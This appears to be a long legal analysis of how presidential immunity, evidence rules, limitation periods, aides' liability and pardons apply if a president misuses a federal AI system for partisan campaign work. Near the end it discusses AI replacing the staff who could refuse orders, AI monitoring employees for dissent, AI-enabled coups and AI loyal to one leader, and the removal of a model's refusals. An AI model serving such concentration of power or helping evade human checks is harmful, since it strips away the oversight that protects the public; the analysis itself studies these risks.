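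The best reply comes from the events that campaign staff and their allies ran. A White House official arranged the position of the stage for the January 6 rally, and the president's chief of staff joined the Georgia call, but neither fact made Trump's conduct official. Two days before the rally, Trump met at the White House with Katrina Pierson, who had just left his campaign, to discuss the speakers. Mehta counted that meeting as evidence of campaign activity because of her role, despite its location. Prosecutors can therefore argue that the use of government resources is only evidence of what the president was doing, and that evidence of a campaign's control can outweigh it.

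Mehta also excluded the cost of taking Trump to the Ellipse, including Secret Service salaries, from the comparison because the government pays such costs whenever a president appears outside the White House. A prosecutor could likewise argue for excluding the standing cost of an AI system that the president can always use, at least if the campaign job was small.

Prosecutors could also reply by pointing to how the government treated the work. The Salute to America was openly a government event, with a page on the White House website. If staff conceal a campaign job or record it as a software test, the executive branch has not presented it as official business. A court can consider that without asking about motive or deciding whether the spending was legal. Prosecutors could also argue from *Meadows* that staff who do party work are acting outside their jobs, so their presence is weak evidence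 of government business. The defence would object that this brings illegality back into the test, and no court has resolved the point.

These replies apply less well to a federal AI system, which could do nearly all the work on a campaign task. In the January 6 cases, private people did most of the work and the government did little. If an AI system did the work, prosecutors would need to show who requested the task, who supplied the instructions and who received the results.

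### The messaging order

The defence can point out that federal employees carry out the messaging order at public expense and that supervising them is a normal part of the presidency. If the president gave the order in the Oval Office and no other evidence of context survived, Mehta's ruling on the Michigan legislators suggests that a court would have to find the order official.

Courts ignore motive, so the purpose of the messages is not enough to show whether the order was official. The circumstances of the order are better evidence. If the party's campaign director wrote the brief, the campaign supplied the voter list, and the party sent the messages under its own name, then the federal system did the job of a campaign supplier, and a court would probably find the order unofficial. The messages' appeals for votes would confirm this.

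The answer would probably change if an agency sent the messages under its own name and described them as information about a new benefit. The agency would organise, promote and pay for the mailing, as with the Salute to America. A president could tailor each version to the recipient's politics and still have a strong claim that the act was official.

Many orders would fall between these examples, and unclear cases result in immunity for the president. A court might also divide the order into separate acts, treating the instruction to staff as official and the delivery of the finished messages to the campaign as unofficial. That would leave a prosecutor with a much narrower case.

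### The solo order

The solo order involves only the president and the campaign, and no agency announces or publishes anything. The D.C. Circuit includes making a political advertisement among its examples of what an office-seeker does.

The main evidence that the act was official is the federal terminal, and the president may also have been in the Oval Office. Location decided the question in the Michigan case only because Mehta had no other evidence of context. Here, the campaign's receipt and use of the advertisements would be strong evidence of a campaign act, especially if campaign staff had asked for them or paid to broadcast them. A court would probably find the act unofficial.

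The result is less certain if the advertisements never reach the campaign. A president might ask the system to write an attack on a rival and then read parts of it at an official press conference. The request could reasonably count as preparation for that event, so the president would probably have immunity.

### A president who cannot run again

The Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so a second-term president can campaign for the party but is no longer a candidate. *Blassingame* addresses a first-term president who seeks a second term, and in *Lee* Trump did not dispute that he was still an office-seeker on January 6. A prosecutor could not start from the premise that a second-term president was seeking office.

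Two judicial statements suggest that a president's party work can be unofficial even when the president is not a candidate. The Supreme Court wrote in 2024 that a president may speak unofficially "perhaps as a candidate for office or party leader", a passage Mehta quoted. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in a separate opinion in *Blassingame* that campaign "or other political events" are unofficial. Neither statement decided a case about a president who was not running, and the word "perhaps" leaves the Supreme Court's statement open to dispute.

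The argument is strongest when the president is helping a chosen successor, for example by having a federal AI system write advertisements for the party's nominee, as a party chairman might. If the presidency has no official interest in whether the incumbent stays, it should have none in who comes next.

Acts aimed at congressional elections are harder to classify. The defence could argue that electing a friendly Congress serves the president's official programme, and cite the weight the Supreme Court gave to votes in Congress when it discussed Trump's talks with Pence. Prosecutors would answer that the president's duties are the same whichever party wins, and that the government's own travel rules separate political trips from official ones even when the president is not on the ballot.

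Prosecutors should win that argument if the party commissions the messages and tells people how to vote. They would probably lose it if an agency sent voters material praising the president's tax plan without mentioning a party or candidate, even in the last week of a midterm campaign. The president would not be on the ballot, and defending a policy is ordinary presidential work.

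## Proving and bringing a case against a former president

A prosecutor who defeats a former president's claim of immunity still has to prove the charge. The Supreme Court (2024) held in *Trump v. United States* that prosecutors may not use a president's immune official acts as evidence to do so, even when every charge concerns unofficial conduct.

The government had proposed a narrower rule. It accepted that a jury could not convict Trump for an immune act, but wanted jurors to hear about such acts for limited purposes, such as showing that he knew his claims of election fraud were false. Chief Justice Roberts answered that this would let prosecutors do indirectly what they could not do directly. He also doubted that a judge's instructions could keep jurors' opinions of a president's policies out of their verdict.

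Justice Barrett did not join this part of the opinion, which left it with five votes. She gave the example of bribery, where prosecutors have to connect a payment to an official act, and jurors who hear only about the payment cannot tell what it was for. Barrett would have relied on the ordinary rules of evidence, which let a judge exclude material if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

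Roberts replied in a footnote that prosecutors may use the public record to show that the president performed the act, and may prove what the president demanded or accepted in return. They may not use testimony or private records of the president or the president's advisers to examine the act itself. This exception answers much of Barrett's objection when a president sells an ambassador's post, because the appointment is public, but it helps prosecutors far less when the act is a secret order to an AI system.

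The rule covers only acts for which the president is immune, so if prosecutors overcome presumptive immunity for an official act, they should be able to use evidence of it.

Prosecutors cannot base an indictment on immune acts. After the ruling, Jack Smith took the election case to a new grand jury, which in August 2024 returned an indictment that omitted the allegations about the Justice Department. Anyone investigating misuse of a federal AI system would likewise have to separate records of immune acts from the system's other records before showing them to a grand jury.

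### The New York business records case

The only criminal trial of a former president so far ended a month before the Supreme Court announced this rule. *New York v. Trump* (2025), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, recounts the case. Shortly before the 2016 election, Trump had his lawyer, Michael Cohen, pay the adult film actress Stormy Daniels $130,000 to keep quiet about a sexual encounter. Trump repaid Cohen in 2017 with monthly cheques that his company recorded as legal fees. On May 30, 2024, a Manhattan jury convicted Trump on 34 counts of falsifying business records. He denies wrongdoing.

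Trump then asked the trial court to throw out the verdict because jurors had heard about his time in the White House. The trial judge refused that December in *People v Trump* (Merchan, 2024). He held that Trump had raised most of the objections too late and that none of the evidence concerned official acts anyway.

Hope Hicks, the White House communications director, had testified about discussing news coverage of the payment with Trump. Merchan reasoned that a conversation about a private matter does not become official just because the other person has a government title. He applied similar reasoning to tweets about Cohen. He also rejected the prosecutors' fallback argument that they could use the tweets as public records even if the tweets were official.

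Trump's best objection was probably to Cohen's testimony about a Federal Election Commission inquiry. According to Cohen, Trump said that Attorney General Jeff Sessions would take care of it. That sounds like a president directing law enforcement, which is a core power. Merchan classified the conversation as unofficial because it concerned Trump as a candidate. He also agreed with prosecutors that the attorney general does not control the commission's civil cases.

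Merchan added that any mistake in admitting evidence was harmless because the remaining evidence of guilt was overwhelming. Trump argued that a mistake about presidential immunity can never be harmless. If a higher court agreed with Trump, a single wrongly admitted log entry could undo a conviction in an AI case, however strong the other evidence was.

On January 10, 2025, Trump received an unconditional discharge, a sentence that carries no punishment. He appealed in the state courts and kept trying to move the case to federal court, which Judge Alvin Hellerstein had refused to allow in 2023 and 2024. In November 2025 the Second Circuit told Hellerstein to consider whether the disputed evidence concerned official acts and, if so, whether using it made the prosecution relate to those acts. Hellerstein refused again on August 28, 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge rejects President Trump's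 attempt to move his criminal hush money* (2026).

The Second Circuit reversed Hellerstein on November 23, 2026. ABC News' *Trump granted new chance to potentially erase his hush money case* (2026) quotes the panel as finding that he erred in holding that a federal officer can never move a state case to federal court after a conviction, and in finding that Trump lacked good cause for filing late. Hellerstein had died in October, so another judge must now rule promptly on whether to move the case, as the Associated Press' *Federal appeals court gives President Donald Trump a path to erasing* (2026) reported. The panel also asked the state courts to take no further steps until then. No decision by the new judge was publicly known in early December 2026.

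The November order does not find that any of the evidence was inadmissible or that the payments were official. Klasfeld (2026), in *Trump likely to lose latest fight over felony convictions*, argued in February that a move to federal court would change little except the speed of the appeal. Speed matters to Trump, whose lawyer told the panel that without a move he would probably wait years for the state courts before he could reach the Supreme Court (Sisak, 2026, *Federal appeals court gives President Donald Trump a path to erasing*). But a move could also affect the result if federal judges read "official" more broadly than Merchan did.

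### AI logs as evidence

A detailed instruction log would usually be the best proof of a partisan order. It could record the president's exact words, the time, the files the system opened, the text it produced and the address it was sent to. Witnesses rarely remember a conversation in that much detail. Under Trump v. United States, even an accurate record of an immune instruction is inadmissible.

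Prosecutors could argue that a log belongs to the agency that runs the system, so it is not a private record of the president or an adviser. The defence would answer that the log contains the president's private instructions, even if an agency stores it, and that Roberts wanted to keep jurors from examining official decisions. The defence probably has the better argument when the instruction is immune. Publishing the log might not help prosecutors, since the footnote lets them use the public record to show that an act took place but not to explore the reasons for it.

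Investigators may still be able to obtain a log even if jurors will never see it. In 1974 the Supreme Court rejected President Nixon's claim that he had an absolute privilege to withhold evidence a prosecutor had subpoenaed. A judge would also have to read the disputed entries before trial to decide which are official.

The rule could badly damage a case over the messaging order. If a court treated only the instruction to staff as official and immune, jurors could see a record of files going from an agency to a campaign, but not the instruction that explains it. Prosecutors would need evidence from the campaign, such as an email asking the White House for the messages. In a case against the president over the file-search order, the rule would probably exclude nearly every useful entry, because those entries would concern an investigation.

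### Which entries a jury could see in the solo order

The solo order is more promising for prosecutors because a court would probably find the request for campaign advertisements unofficial. A judge would still have to consider each log entry separately. The table assumes one evening's session, with a log that mixes campaign and government work.

| Log entry | Could the jury see it? | Main reason |
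|---|---|---|
| The president's account signs in | Yes | It shows use of the system, not an official decision |
| The user accepts terms that limit the system to government work | Yes | Every user accepts the same terms |
| The president asks for a summary of an intelligence report | No | This is official work |
| The president uploads a brief from the campaign | Yes | The campaign wrote it for its own use |
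| The president asks for six advertisements attacking a rival | Yes | Making political advertisements is a candidate's work |
| The president asks whether the Justice Department is investigating the rival | Probably not | Supervising investigations is a core power |
| The president asks for a version to read at an official press conference | Probably not | The president is preparing for an official event |
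| The system sends the advertisements to the campaign | Yes | Supplying a campaign is not a presidential duty |
| An agency's own computing job waits in the queue | Yes | The entry records the system's workload, not a presidential act |

The entry about the terms of use could help prove a charge of converting government property, which requires proof that the president knew the facts that made the use wrongful. In New York, Trump objected to the use as evidence of a financial disclosure form he had filed as president. Merchan ruled that the form was not an official act because other federal officials and candidates must file it too. A president who clicks through the same terms as every other user is in a similar position.

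A warning from a White House lawyer would be stronger evidence of knowledge but harder to use. Merchan's reasoning about Hicks suggests that a conversation about campaign advertisements is unofficial, whoever takes part. But the defence would say the conversation was official because the lawyer was advising the president on the use of government equipment. The Supreme Court rejected the government's plan to prove Trump's knowledge through his official conversations.

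Excluding some entries could also make the others misleading. If the president asked about a Justice Department investigation and then told the system to "put that in the third advertisement", jurors who saw only the instruction wouldn't know what "that" meant, and the judge might exclude the instruction too.

Prosecutors would also have to prove who was typing, because a sign-in identifies only an account. No employee took part in the solo order, so they might call an assistant to describe how the president normally used the system. Madeleine Westerhout, Trump's assistant in the White House, gave similar evidence in his New York case about his working habits and use of social media. Merchan found that her testimony concerned unofficial conduct. If a federal court disagrees, prosecutors in a solo case could lose one of their few ways to show that the president typed the order.

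### Who could bring a federal case

The Justice Department will not charge a sitting president, for reasons set out in *A Sitting President's Amenability to Indictment and Criminal Prosecution*, an October 2000 opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). A criminal defendant has to prepare a defence and normally attend the trial, which would take a president away from the job. An indictment would also weaken the president's standing at home and abroad, even before a trial. OLC preferred to rule out all such prosecutions because it thought it too risky to predict which ones would burden a president lightly enough to allow.

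No court has decided whether the Constitution requires this policy. OLC considered a possible compromise in a 1973 memo on charging a vice president. According to Lawfare, OLC wrote that prosecutors could indict before the statute of limitations expired, and it treated the timing of the trial as a question of strategy. Applying this approach to a president would preserve the charge until the term ended, but it would conflict with OLC's 2000 opinion, which treats the indictment itself as a serious harm to the presidency.

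Even without the policy, a president could do much to prevent an investigation. Control of the Justice Department's investigations is a core power, so a president who ordered the department not to examine a federal AI system's log would probably have absolute immunity for that order. Even Justice Barrett, who read core powers narrowly, agreed that they include supervising and dismissing the department's senior officials.

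An attorney general can appoint a special counsel to make an investigation more independent of the president, but judges and lawyers dispute whether that office is legal. Justice Thomas wrote in 2024 that he could find no statute that clearly created it. Two weeks later, a federal judge in Florida dismissed the classified documents case against Trump on that ground.

In practice, an investigation of the president would probably have to wait for the next administration, and it might never begin if the next president belonged to the same party.

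The policy can also end a case already under way. After Trump won the 2024 election, the department decided that the Constitution required it to drop the federal election case before his inauguration, CBS News reported. The case was then almost 16 months old and had not reached trial. In *United States of America v. Donald J. Trump*, Chutkan (2024) dismissed it on November 25 without prejudice, which leaves prosecutors free to refile the charges. She noted the government's view that a sitting president's immunity is temporary.

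### The time limit for charges

CBS News reported that prosecutors could charge Trump again after he leaves office in January 2029. emptywheel's *Without Prejudice Jack Smith Moves to Dismiss the DC Case* (2024) gave January 6, 2026, as the last possible date. Federal prosecutors generally have five years from the crime to bring charges, so the earlier date is right under the ordinary rule. That deadline has passed, so to bring a new case over the same acts, prosecutors would have to persuade a court that the five-year period was paused while Trump was president.

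No federal statute expressly pauses the statute of limitations while a president is in office. Prosecutors would have to rely on equitable tolling, a doctrine that lets courts extend a deadline for fairness in exceptional circumstances. OLC wrote in 2000 that courts had suggested the doctrine could apply in criminal cases, though only rarely. Time's *A former lawyer for Vice President Spiro Agnew recommends a solution* describes it as well established in civil cases but never applied to a criminal time limit. Both accounts can be correct, since courts can accept that the doctrine could apply in criminal cases without ever having applied it in one.

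A prosecutor could argue that the limitations period should pause while a president is in office, because a president should not escape a charge that the presidency itself delayed. The defence would reply that Congress set the limit and chose the exceptions, and that the delay comes from the Justice Department's own policy, not a court order. Courts usually read criminal time limits in the defendant's favour, so a prosecutor should assume that the period keeps running.

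Some charges expire sooner. The tax code sets a three-year limit for most tax crimes, apparently including unlawful disclosure of tax returns and presidential requests for audits. The most serious privacy charge in the matching order could therefore be among the first to lapse. For a conspiracy to commit a crime or defraud the government, the time limit normally runs from the conspirators' last step towards their aim, so campaign work that continued for several weeks could give prosecutors a little more time.

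### State charges

State prosecutors do not answer to the president, and a presidential pardon does not cover state crimes. They would probably still have to wait until the president left office, because a state trial would take as much of a president's time as a federal one.

The first difficulty for prosecutors would be finding a suitable crime. New York's felony of falsifying business records requires a false entry in an enterprise's records and an intent to defraud that includes an intent to commit or conceal another crime. A campaign that received advertisements from a federal AI system might record them as a consultant's work to hide their source. Prosecutors would have to identify the other crime and show that the president caused the false entry or helped someone else make it.

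The president's lawyers would argue that federal campaign finance law overrides a state charge about money in a federal election. Trump has made a similar argument in the New York case, and the Second Circuit left it open in 2025. State laws on theft, computer misuse or false challenges to voter registrations might avoid that problem, depending on their wording and on whether enough of the conduct took place in the state.

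A former president could then try to move the case to federal court. The federal officer removal statute allows this if the prosecution is "for or relating to" an act under colour of federal office and the defendant has a plausible federal defence. The defendant usually has to file within 30 days of arraignment, or before trial starts if that is sooner. The state would still prosecute under its own law, but before a federal judge.

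Trump argues that a prosecution relates to official acts whenever prosecutors use such acts as evidence, even if the charge concerns private conduct. If courts accept this, a state prosecution could be removed to federal court because the prosecutor showed jurors a president's official AI prompts. The result may also depend on the state, since *Georgia v. Meadows* allows only current officers to remove cases in the Eleventh Circuit.

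The defence could also claim Supremacy Clause immunity, which protects federal officers from state prosecution for carrying out their duties. The clause is the part of the Constitution that puts federal law above state law. As Merchan described the test, the defendant must show that federal law authorised the act and that the defendant did no more than was "necessary and proper" to perform it.

This defence is narrower than presidential immunity, because a president can be immune for an official act without showing that the act was lawful. No federal law authorises a president to make campaign advertisements on a government system, so the defence should fail in the solo order. It would have more force in the file-search order, because federal law does authorise investigations. The parties would then dispute whether searching for damaging material on one candidate was a necessary and proper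 way to investigate.

### Dates for one order

Suppose a president takes office in January 2029, serves one term, and gives the solo order in the second year, shortly before the midterm elections. The campaign receives the advertisements the same day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2029 | The president takes office |
| October 1, 2030 | The president gives the order |
| January 20, 2033 | The term ends, and Justice Department policy no longer prevents a charge |
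| October 1, 2033 | Last day for a tax crime with a three-year limit, if the order also involved one |
| October 1, 2035 | Last day for most federal charges |
| January 20, 2038 | Last day for those charges if a court stops the clock during the term |

Federal prosecutors would have a little over 32 months after the end of the term to bring charges before the ordinary deadline, though the trial could finish later. Smith indicted Trump in the election case a little over 30 months after Trump left office, and the same pace here would leave about two months to spare. Investigators might also learn of a secret order only after the new administration had examined the system's logs, if anyone had kept them.

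If the president won re-election in 2032, the second term would end on January 20, 2037, more than 15 months after the ordinary deadline. The department's policy would then have prevented a federal charge throughout the period when the law allowed one.

A state might have longer to bring charges. New York generally allows five years for a felony, but it can extend that by up to five years for time the defendant was continuously outside the state. A president who lived in Washington could therefore face a New York charge as late as October 1, 2040, if the conduct was a crime under New York law.

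## Staff and contractors who carry out the order

Even if a former president is immune, the people who carried out the president's orders may not be. Some scholars argue that this makes the 2024 immunity ruling less dangerous than it looks. Jack Goldsmith wrote in Lawfare that the ruling's critics had a misleading picture of how criminal law applies to the presidency. In a longer article that Morrison quotes, Goldsmith called the criminal liability of subordinates "an important hurdle" for a lawless president. Zachary Price, another law professor, thinks their liability may matter even more now that presidents have immunity.

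Two past episodes give the argument some support. *Writing a Rule for the Aegis* (Squires, 2025) describes a 2004 dispute in which the Justice Department concluded that some warrantless wiretapping was illegal and President George W. Bush declared it lawful anyway. Senior officials threatened to resign, many of them because they feared prosecution, and the White House gave way. In January 2021, according to ABC 17 News, top Justice Department officials threatened to quit together if Trump made Jeffrey Clark acting attorney general, and Trump backed down.

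Fear of prison may not have been the main reason in every case. ABC 17 News quoted one observer who thought other things motivate most people in public life. Resignations also fail to stop an order if the president can find replacements. In February 2025, about half a dozen officials resigned rather than help drop the criminal case against Eric Adams, then mayor of New York. The Justice Department found other lawyers to sign the request, and a judge dismissed the case in April.

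### Whether aides share the president's immunity

The Supreme Court's opinion does not discuss immunity for aides. At oral argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that everyone below the president who followed an unlawful order could be prosecuted, but the majority opinion does not say this. Most commentators still think aides can be charged, because Chief Justice Roberts based immunity on the president's unique position.

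Morrison thinks they are wrong about core powers. He distinguishes between two kinds of immunity. Remedial immunity protects someone from a particular penalty, although the act may still be illegal. Substantive immunity means that Congress had no power to forbid the act. A president's immunity for ordinary official acts is remedial, so aides do not share it. Immunity for core powers is substantive, and presidents use those powers through other people, so Morrison reasons that Congress cannot punish those people either.

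Morrison cites *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court refused to enforce a passport law against the secretary of state because it interfered with the president's exclusive power to recognise foreign governments. By the same logic, aides using a core power would also be safe from lawsuits and perhaps from disbarment. He finds this result deeply troubling and wants the Court to define core powers more narrowly.

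Squires expects aides to gain protection in a different way. When courts have protected presidents, they have often extended some of that protection to staff, reasoning that frightened staff cannot carry out a president's decisions. In 1982, the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from damages and, on the same day, gave their aides a broad qualified immunity. Squires fears that courts will invent a criminal version of that immunity, which would protect officials unless they broke a clearly established criminal law that a reasonable official would have known applied.

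Squires opposes such a rule. If officials cannot do their jobs without immunity from criminal law, that suggests the presidency operates at or beyond the limits of the law. The usual reason for protecting officials is that they need to execute the laws with energy, which is a poor reason to protect them when they break those laws.

Aides have already claimed immunity. Clark did so in disciplinary proceedings before the District of Columbia bar, but a hearing committee rejected the claim in August 2024 because Trump v. United States addressed only the president. Mark Meadows made a similar argument when he asked the Supreme Court to let him move his Georgia case to federal court, and the Court declined to hear the case. Judge Britt Grant of the Eleventh Circuit was more sympathetic, writing in a related case in October 2024 that the Supreme Court's concern about distorted decisions gave additional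 support for protecting former officers. When Squires published in 2025, no federal court had decided whether an aide has this immunity.

Under Morrison's theory, staff who carry out the messaging order have no immunity, because producing party messages is not a core power. Social Security staff who build lists of likely supporters under the matching order have none either. The qualified immunity that Squires fears might help a manager charged under section 610, the ban on commanding staff to do political work, if a court thought it was unclear how the section applied. It would not help an IRS employee who sent tax returns to a campaign, because the tax code plainly forbids that.

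Staff have the best claim to immunity when they carry out the file-search order, the most abusive of the four. Morrison concludes that if the president cannot be prosecuted for ordering a sham investigation, officials who conduct it at the president's direction cannot be prosecuted either. The same would be true of a White House aide who passed on a president's request for a tax audit, if a court held the president immune for making it.

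Morrison suggests that a president's power over investigations should not include a power to violate constitutional rights, so investigators who pursued a candidate because of the candidate's political views could face charges under section 241, the civil rights conspiracy law. But he warns that some sham investigations don't violate anyone's constitutional rights. Officials would also have to show that they were following the president's direction, which could be difficult for an analyst several levels below the White House.

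Aides may be hard to convict even without immunity. Squires argues that the rule against using a president's immune official acts as evidence would presumably apply at an aide's trial too. That is uncertain, because the Supreme Court announced the rule to protect presidents from prosecution. An aide who claimed to have followed orders might also want the jury to hear them.

### Defences for people who followed instructions

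A president's order does not make an illegal act legal. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for damages after he seized a ship under instructions from President John Adams's administration that went further than the statute allowed. Modern criminal law is more lenient toward people who reasonably believed they had permission.

In 1971 a secret unit in the Nixon White House arranged a burglary at the office of a psychiatrist who had treated Daniel Ellsberg, the man who leaked the Pentagon Papers. In *United States v. Barker* (1976), the D.C. Circuit overturned the convictions of two of the burglars, who said they had believed that their recruiter, E. Howard Hunt, had government authority for the operation. The court upheld the conviction of John Ehrlichman, a senior White House adviser who had approved the burglary.

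*Barker* supports a defence of apparent public authority for someone who reasonably but mistakenly believed that an official could authorise the act. Many other courts require that the official actually had the power to authorise it. An engineer might use the defence if a White House aide had described the matching order as a lawful security programme. The defence would be much less convincing for an engineer who had agreed to write party leaflets, because few people would think an aide could authorise that.

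A written opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) gives staff more protection. In 2009, when the department released OLC's memos on CIA interrogations, it said that prosecuting people for conduct it had approved in advance would be unfair. Declining to prosecute in such cases is a custom, and a later administration could abandon it. Price would protect only officials whose reliance on the opinion was objectively reasonable.

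Squires points out that a president planning something plainly illegal may not want to ask OLC for an opinion, and that staff cannot claim to have relied on an opinion written after they acted. OLC's advice may also have become less independent, because a February 2025 executive order forbids employees acting in their official capacity to advance a legal interpretation that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. Squires argues that officials should therefore be more suspicious of favourable opinions. It is fair to expect this of an agency's chief lawyer, but perhaps not of an engineer.

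Lack of intent is often the simplest defence. Most of the relevant crimes require a political purpose or knowledge of the facts that made the act wrong. A contractor's engineer who sees only a request to process two files may have neither. The defence weakens if the engineer strongly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided finding out, because courts can treat that as knowledge.

Service members must obey lawful orders, and military law generally excuses them for following an illegal one unless they knew, or any sensible person would have known, that it was illegal. Bloomberg Law's *Chutkan Has Discretion in Trump Immunity Case. She Should Use It* (2024) warned that presidential immunity would cause "profound confusion" in the chain of command, because subordinates could still be prosecuted. A sailor should recognise the problem with an order to write campaign advertisements on GenAI.mil,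 but might not see one in an order to analyse foreign propaganda about a candidate.

### How pardons weaken the threat

A president can pardon any federal crime, even before anyone has been charged, as Gerald Ford did for Richard Nixon in 1974. A president cannot pardon a crime before it is committed, but can tell staff that a pardon will follow. Because pardoning is a core power, the president has absolute immunity for granting the pardon. A pardon does not cover state crimes or prevent discipline under the Hatch Act.

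Squires doubts that officials can rely on pardons. Pardoning allies hurts presidents politically, and aides need the pardon before their president leaves office, since most would face charges only afterwards. Meadows reportedly asked for one after January 6, 2021, and did not get it. Presidents have often waited until the end of their terms to grant controversial pardons. George H. W. Bush, for example, pardoned six people involved in the Iran-Contra affair on Christmas Eve 1992, less than a month before he left office.

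More recent pardons suggest that granting them has become less politically damaging. On January 20, 2025, in his last hours as president, Joe Biden pardoned General Mark Milley and others who had not been charged but whom Trump might have tried to prosecute. Trump granted clemency that same day to about 1,500 people charged over the attack on the Capitol. In November 2025, in the first year of his term, he pardoned Meadows, Clark, Rudy Giuliani and dozens of others over their efforts to overturn the 2020 election. None of them faced federal charges for those efforts at the time, and the pardons did not remove the state charges against some of them.

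Meadows waited almost five years for his pardon and got it only because Trump won another election. An aide to a president who is leaving politics would not have that second chance at a pardon. Even so, an official deciding whether to obey a partisan order now has good evidence that a president may protect people who help.

Protect Democracy's *Checking the pardon power* argues that the Constitution limits this protection, because presidents swear to execute their office faithfully and so may not use pardons to exempt themselves from the law. No court has cancelled a pardon for that reason.

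A pardon can help prosecutors by turning an aide into a potential witness against the former president. Because a pardoned person no longer risks a federal conviction for the pardoned crime, they generally cannot invoke the right against self-incrimination to avoid testifying about it, unless the testimony could lead to state charges.

### How many people the messaging order needs

The threat of punishment works best when an order needs many people who understand what they are doing. Suppose the president's party wants to send 100,000 voters an individually written message in the four weeks before an election. A writer who takes ten minutes per message and works eight hours a day for 20 days produces 960 messages. A checker who spends one minute per message can read 9,600 in the same period.

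100,000 ÷ 960 = 104.2, so the job needs 105 writers

100,000 ÷ 9,600 = 10.4, so it needs 11 checkers

Also assume one supervisor for every ten writers and checkers, three analysts to prepare the voter data, and one aide to pass on the order. With a federal AI system, one engineer loads the data and runs the job, and one checker spends about 17 hours reading a sample of 1,000 messages.

A campaign without AI would probably not write to every voter individually. It might divide them into 200 groups and spend four hours on a message for each group, which would take five writers. The table includes this cheaper method.

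| Role | People write to each voter | People write to 200 groups | AI system writes to each voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aide | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Analysts or engineers | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Writers | 105 | 5 | 0 |
| Checkers | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Supervisors | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 132 | 11 | 3 |

With the AI system, three people can write individual messages that would otherwise take 132, so it replaces 129 people if the party insists on individual messages. If the party would have accepted group messages, which take 11 people to write, the system replaces only eight. The first figure is somewhat misleading because few campaigns would ever have hired 132 people, but the three people using AI do produce individual messages, which the 11 could not.

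Judging by other government work, this reduction in staff is plausible. Rozenshtein (2025) reports in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI video analysis programme, can do what once required 2,000. At that ratio, two people could replace the 132.

The risk of exposure falls when fewer people are involved. If each person had a 2 per cent chance of refusing and reporting the order, regardless of what the others did, the chance that at least one of *n* people would report it would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 93 per cent for 132 people, 20 per cent for 11 and 6 per cent for three. These figures are only illustrative, because real people influence one another. They probably understate the advantage of a small team, because a president can find three loyal people more easily than 132.

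The writers would also be the people most likely to understand the order, since anyone writing hundreds of appeals for a party would notice. The technicians who keep the servers running may not know what the system is producing. Automation therefore removes the people the law could most easily deter, and some of those who remain have a good defence.

### The argument that AI frees presidents from their staff

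Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that practical limits have restrained presidents more than constitutional ones. A president cannot supervise nearly three million employees, and career staff can delay or quietly resist instructions they dislike. Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove these limits, because agencies could train a model on a president's speeches and past decisions, then require staff to check their own decisions against it.

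AI could also help a president monitor the staff who remain. According to Rozenshtein, DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model in early 2025 to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. He argues that the same methods could search staff messages for signs of dissent. An engineer who expected such monitoring might fear retaliation from the president now more than prosecution several years later.

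*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues more broadly that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that the possibility of refusal has been a check on them. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could take power without persuading many others to help. The paper lists AI that is loyal to a particular leader among the dangers. Partisan messaging is far less serious than a coup, but in both cases a leader using AI would need less cooperation from other people.

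Goldsmith questioned this kind of forecast when he interviewed Rozenshtein in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He doubted that the government was competent enough to build such a system within three to five years, or that a model could reliably predict what a president would want. He also thought that presidents might still prefer to delegate decisions to experts. Rozenshtein replied that AI only has to follow a president's wishes better than human officials do, and that even a presidency 10 per cent more powerful would matter.

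Goldsmith's doubts are reasonable for a system meant to run whole agencies. They apply much less to the messaging order, because writing political messages doesn't require a model of the president's views on thousands of subjects, and an official can already ask a rented chatbot to write them.

### The people a president would still need

A large AI job still depends on people to create accounts, give the system access to the voter data and move the finished messages to the party. Security staff may notice a large transfer of files to an outside address. If a company supplies the model, its staff may also notice unusual use, and the company may keep records that the president cannot delete.

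Each person on a small team probably knows more than each person on a large one. One of 105 writers would have seen about 950 of the 100,000 messages, but the engineer who ran the AI job saw the instructions, the data and the destination. That engineer would be a better witness and would be easier to identify, because there would be only two other suspects. Prosecutors could offer the engineer a lighter sentence for testifying against the aide.

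This helps more with punishment than with deterrence. The record may go unread for months, as happened with DOGE's voter data agreement, and if it comes to light only after the election, it will not stop a president who cares mainly about winning. Security staff may also assume that a request from the White House is authorised.

Suppliers can be a useful check because they have their own lawyers and reputations to protect, but a company that depends on federal contracts has a strong reason to accept the government's assurance that a job is lawful. The Hatch Act doesn't cover suppliers' staff, but criminal laws that apply to "any person" do. These staff would probably have a weaker claim than federal officials to share the president's immunity for core powers, although no court has decided this.

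The AI system itself might refuse. Rozenshtein discusses proposals for "law-following AI", which developers would train to reject illegal requests, but he notes that developers still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. The threat of prison cannot deter software, so the protection would depend on how the system was designed and who could change it. A president who wanted to remove a refusal would probably need an engineer, who would have good reason to suspect that the request was illegal.

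### Deterrence when the president acts alone

In the solo order, no employee knows about the request, so none can refuse it, and aides' immunity and pardons for aides hardly matter.

Some people outside the government could still fear prosecution. Campaign staff who asked the president to use the federal system might be charged as conspirators, and presidential immunity does not cover them. But the president could send them finished advertisements without saying where they came from, and staff who did not know the source would have done nothing wrong.

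The president may later need help to hide what happened, because someone else has to delete the system's logs unless the president can do it personally. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime under section 1519 of Title 18, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and an engineer told to delete the logs would have an obvious reason to ask why. The law might therefore deter the cover-up better than the original misuse, at least if the president had not promised the engineer a pardon.

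Otherwise the law has to deter the president directly. That is possible because writing campaign advertisements is probably an unofficial act, for which a president has no immunity. The president could try to escape a later federal charge with a self-pardon. OLC advised in 1974 that presidents cannot pardon themselves, because nobody may be the judge in their own case, but no court has decided the question. A more reliable way would be to resign shortly before the term ends and be pardoned by the vice president, who would then be president. This would require the vice president's cooperation.

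## What Congress could change

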